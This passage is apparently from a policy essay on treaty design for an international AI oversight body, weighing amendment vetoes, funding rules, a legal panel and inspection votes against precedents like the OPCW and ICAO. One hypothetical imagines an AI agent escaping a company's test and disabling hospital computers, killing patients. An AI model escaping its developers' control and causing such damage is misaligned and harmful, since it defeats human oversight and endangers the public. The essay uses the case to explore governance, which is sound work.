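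Suppose an AI body has the illustrative clause with its three extra paragraphs. Amendments need the consent of two-thirds of all members, including the United States and China. Ordinary decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Donors may pay only for approved tasks, and a legal panel rules on the mandate's scope. The body receives three proposals in its first few years.

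| Device | Amendment on harmful content | Donor programme on information integrity | Power to assign blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Supporters must change it openly | Supporters must claim a link to a listed danger | No effect |
| Exclusion clause | Supporters must change this too | Blocks ratings of content | No effect |
| No implied powers | No effect | Weak | Blocks it, if the treaty states no such power |
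| Voting rule and founder veto | Block it if either founder objects | No effect unless members vote on gifts | Block it, if it counts as an amendment |
| Funding rule | No effect | Blocks it until members approve the task | Weak, since dues could pay |
| Legal panel | No effect | Can stop it before it starts | Decides which vote it needs |

The harmful-content amendment would add a third danger to paragraph 1, "that an AI system will produce content that causes serious public harm". Its sponsors argue that forged videos have started riots and that riots kill people. An ordinary two-thirds rule might not stop the amendment, and would not have stopped the late addition at the 2012 telecommunications conference, but here the United States can block the amendment alone. The legal panel has no role, because an amendment is the proper way to change the mandate.

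Undecided governments may want a way to refuse to expand the mandate without sounding indifferent to riots. Anjum and Abdalla report that in the cybercrime talks, Britain asks whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international frameworks leave a real gap. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct. Both tests would help, but neither settles the matter. AI plainly changes the scale of forgery, so a sponsor could pass Norway's test with a well-chosen example.

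A narrower amendment would be much more likely to succeed. Washington and Beijing both accept bans on child sexual abuse material, and few governments would vote against one. The body would then have staff who judge content, and the next proposal would only need to extend their work. The limit would have moved despite the founders' veto, because both would have agreed to the change. The founders could avoid this by leaving the subject to the cybercrime convention, which already covers it.

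The second proposal needs no amendment. A group of European governments and a foundation offer ten million dollars for a programme on "information integrity in AI emergencies". They reason that false messages could keep people from getting treatment after an AI-assisted biological attack, which links the programme indirectly to paragraph 1(a). The body's staff want the programme because it would pay for twelve posts.

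In a body without a funding rule, the staff could accept the money and start work within months. Under these rules, the proposal first goes to the members as a new task, and one of them asks the panel for a ruling. The panel would probably approve only part of it. Staff may study how people respond to warnings during an outbreak, because that does not require them to assess what anyone says. Paragraph 3 bars them from collecting false messages, scoring chatbots for accuracy about vaccines or asking platforms to remove posts. The donors might decide that the remaining work is not worth ten million dollars and offer the money elsewhere.

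The panel is the device most likely to fail here, because it acts only when a member asks. If no government is willing to offend the donors, the panel will not act. The treaty could require the panel to rule on every new programme that depends mainly on gifts, but this would delay many harmless programmes.

The power to assign blame is harder to judge. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test and disables hospital computers in three countries, and patients die. Members want the body to announce which company was at fault. The incident clearly falls within paragraph 1(b), so neither the list nor the exclusion clause affects the proposal. Under the OPCW's rules, a two-thirds vote would be enough to approve it.

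Paragraphs 4 and 5 would probably require an amendment, and the government of the company concerned could refuse to consent. But supporters would search the treaty for a stated power close to the one they want, as Britain did in 2018. If inspectors may already report "the cause of an incident", that arguably includes naming the company. The panel would have to distinguish between explaining what happened and saying who should be held responsible.

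The founders of an AI body could have its staff investigate the causes of an incident without assigning blame. International rules on air accidents already work this way: investigators look for causes to prevent further accidents, and do not apportion blame or liability. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Dutch safety investigators identified the type of missile but not who had fired it. In May 2025 the council of the UN's aviation agency found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations, using a separate dispute procedure that had been in the 1944 aviation treaty from the start. An AI treaty could let staff publish which model escaped, how it did so and which safeguards failed, and leave responsibility to courts or to a dispute between governments. Readers could often guess who was at fault, and governments would have to accept that before they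 signed.

### What the devices would cost

Some of these devices would have stopped changes that most governments now consider sensible. A strict rule against implied powers might have kept the IAEA from taking on its security work in 2002, and a limit on gifts would have made that work hard to fund.

An AI body is likely to meet the same problem sooner. Its founders would be listing the dangers of a technology that changes every few months, and they have already left out most cyberattacks for political reasons. If AI systems began to cause mass harm through something other than weapons or loss of control, the staff might see it first but have no authority to investigate. The Kigali amendment took effect two and a quarter years after it was agreed, and a similar delay for AI could be far too long.

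One compromise is to let the body study a possible new danger for eighteen months, without inspections or public ratings, if a majority of members ask. The study would then stop unless members amended the treaty. This would give governments evidence for an amendment in time for it to be useful. But it would also give supporters of content control an easier first step toward expanding the mandate, because the experts working on a study would have an interest in continuing it. So the exclusion clause should apply to studies too.

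Vetoes have a different drawback, because a state can use the same power to block both content rules and inspections of its own laboratories. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the council approves short-notice inspections and its decisions require consensus, so on a literal reading either the United States or China could refuse an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues also expect each of these powers to watch the other with its own intelligence services, which reduces the problem for those two countries but not for members without such services.

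The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a vote to stop an inspection rather than to start one. When one member demands a short-notice inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members, 31 of 41, vote against it within twelve hours, so no single government can block it. No member used the procedure in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another government so openly is a serious step, so how well it would work in a real dispute is unknown.

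An AI treaty could use both rules, with a founder veto over new subjects and powers and a reversed vote on individual inspections. China could then stop the body from taking up American chip exports but could not veto an inspection of a Chinese laboratory, and the United States would be in the same position. This is probably the best arrangement for the body's work, but it is also the one both governments would find hardest to sign, since each would give up the veto where it would most want to use it.
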